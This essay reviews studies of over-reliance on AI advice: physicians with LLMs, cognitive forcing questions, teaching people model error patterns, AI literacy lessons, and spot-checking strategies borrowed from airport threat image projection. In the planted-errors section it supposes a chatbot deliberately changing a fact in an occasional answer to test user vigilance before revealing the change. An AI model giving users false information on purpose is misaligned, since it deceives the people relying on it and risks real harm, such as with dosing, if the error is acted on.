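In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then again with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. Doctors resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they thought no source supported it, but only 35% when they thought one did. Answering first evidently did little to protect them from a wrong answer with a convincing citation. However, some doctors may have judged a source more generously because the answer had already persuaded them, and the study had no group that saw the advice first.

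*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting an AI from the start with answering first, in a randomised trial of 70 doctors. Those who consulted the AI, a customised GPT-4, from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% is not reliable. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds instead of 631, also not a reliable difference), and those doctors scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so doctors had little opportunity to benefit from being more sceptical.

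Forcing can also mean asking people questions about the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

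People who examined assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those who answered what-if questions, but not reliably less often than the control group. The trial is therefore weak evidence that either kind of question is better than none. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work accurately. But that analysis also shows higher accuracy on the faulty tasks, whereas the unadjusted figures show lower accuracy, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

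Overall workload did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but those who answered them accepted more faulty work than any other group.

### Teaching where a model fails

One approach is to teach people which questions a model tends to get wrong, instead of making them think harder about every answer. Mozannar and colleagues tried this in 2023 with software that grouped the questions a model answered badly and described each group. Studying the descriptions did not improve people's accuracy when they answered exam questions with GPT-3.5's help.

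Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, and measured two properties of each group of questions:

coverage = errors in the group / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

A lesson with high coverage addresses many of the model's mistakes, and one with a high error ratio doesn't warn people away from too many good answers. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong.

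On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2%, so someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. If this holds for newer models, there may be fewer patterns to teach people as models improve.

The software also has to find the patterns without help. Stringham and colleagues scored its descriptions against the known groups from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method from the 2023 trial never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. Showing a language model the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

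Finally, the researchers changed how they measured learning. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. They then studied the 2023 descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's errors, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

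The gain was also uneven. Correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Accuracy declined in four subjects, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them.

Anticipating an error does not necessarily improve the final answer. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model is right two-thirds of the time, so someone who avoids using it does better only if they would be right more often than that on their own. This may explain why the 2023 trial found no gain in joint accuracy, though Stringham and colleagues did not measure joint accuracy. Their measure is more relevant to people who can look up the answer or ask someone else.

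Ibrahim and colleagues suggest giving the public simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users.

### Lessons and courses

General lessons about AI have a mixed record. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a random selection of final-year school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reliably reduce this share. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text may also have made students reject more of the correct recommendations.

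A longer, more practical lesson did change pupils' behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models fail and gave pupils practice in judging and revising requests to a chatbot. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested request. Half of these requests left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

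After using one of the poor requests, trained pupils asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained pupils. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final work scored 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. Their d′ for telling good requests from poor ones was 0.53, compared with 0.28, but this difference could be due to chance. The school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the trained classes may already have been better at science. The results also don't show whether the habit lasted longer than two days.

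The contrast between these studies suggests that practice matters more than information, but the studies also differed in their pupils, tasks and designs. A lesson about specific errors also reduced overreliance in Skitka's flight simulations, and combining pay with feedback reduced it in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

Literacy test scores are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale, but not on the scale's questions about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees for a robotics competition improved on quizzes about their course but not significantly on broader tests of AI literacy.

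Practising with an AI's help may not build skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people spotted misinformation better while a chatbot helped them, but became steadily less accurate on the items they then judged alone. The researchers attribute this decline partly to short-term dependence or fatigue.

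### Planted errors as practice and spot checks

Planting errors gives people practice with feedback and a record of what they miss. Airports already do this with software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff search the bag. The method is meant to counteract the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a similar problem in simulated camera surveillance, where people missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours.

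*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted threats can measure vigilance, but it does not show that planted threats improve vigilance, because all the screeners worked with them.

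A chatbot could use the same procedure. It might change "four hours" to "three hours" in an occasional answer, record whether the user objects, and then reveal the change. It would have to reveal it before anyone acted on the error, which is easier to guarantee in training or paid review than in ordinary use.

Measuring one person's vigilance would also take a long time. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, someone who read 20 chatbot answers a day would need almost six months to see 100 planted errors. Scores that have consequences for an individual should have a reliability higher than 0.7.

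A greater risk is that people learn to find only the planted kind of error. Changed numbers are easy to plant, so users might get better at checking numbers but not at noticing a missing warning. They might also learn to recognise signs of tampering, since screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. A fair test would therefore use natural errors of several kinds, much as covert tests use real objects. It would also count false alarms, which rose when Wolfe's group gave people bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Airport staff respond to a false alarm by searching a bag, but chatbot users have to do the extra checking themselves and may soon tire of it.

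### Choosing what to check and who checks it

A reader who can't check everything could check a random sample. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, one of them false, and every check is reliable. Checking five claims at random finds the false one 25% of the time (5 ÷ 20). To have a 95% chance of finding it, the reader would have to check 19. If three claims were false, checking five would find at least one of them 60% of the time. Random samples are therefore better at revealing that an answer is generally poor than at finding a single mistake.

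Checking the claims where an error would cost the most prevents more loss than checking the same number at random. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. An error would cost $200 in any of five claims, such as doses and deadlines, and $10 in any of the other 15. Checking five claims at random prevents an average loss of $14.38, while checking the five costly ones prevents an average loss of $50. Both methods have a 25% chance of finding the error, but the second finds only the expensive ones. Neither method finds omissions, so the reader also has to ask what the answer should have included.

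A second reader can catch errors the first one missed, provided that they judge independently. If each reader misses 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 36%. A second reader also adds false alarms. If each wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, also independently, 19% of right answers are rejected by at least one reader. A second reader helps less when both find the same errors hard to see, or when one knows the other's verdict.

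An AI used as a second reader has the same weakness. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. In the transcripts, the doctor's answer appeared to influence its analysis anyway. It would be safer to give the AI only the case and compare the two answers afterwards.

Specialists are more likely to recognise an error, but their time is expensive. If 5% of claims are wrong and a specialist finds 80% of the errors for $15 a claim, consulting one pays only when an error would cost more than $375 (15 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8)). An organisation could therefore send a specialist every claim where an error would cost more than that, whether or not the claim looked suspicious. In luggage screening, by contrast, a bag normally gets a closer search only if the screener suspects something. The three-hour gap between paracetamol doses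 looks reasonable, so it would reach a pharmacist under a rule that covered every dose but not under one based on suspicion.
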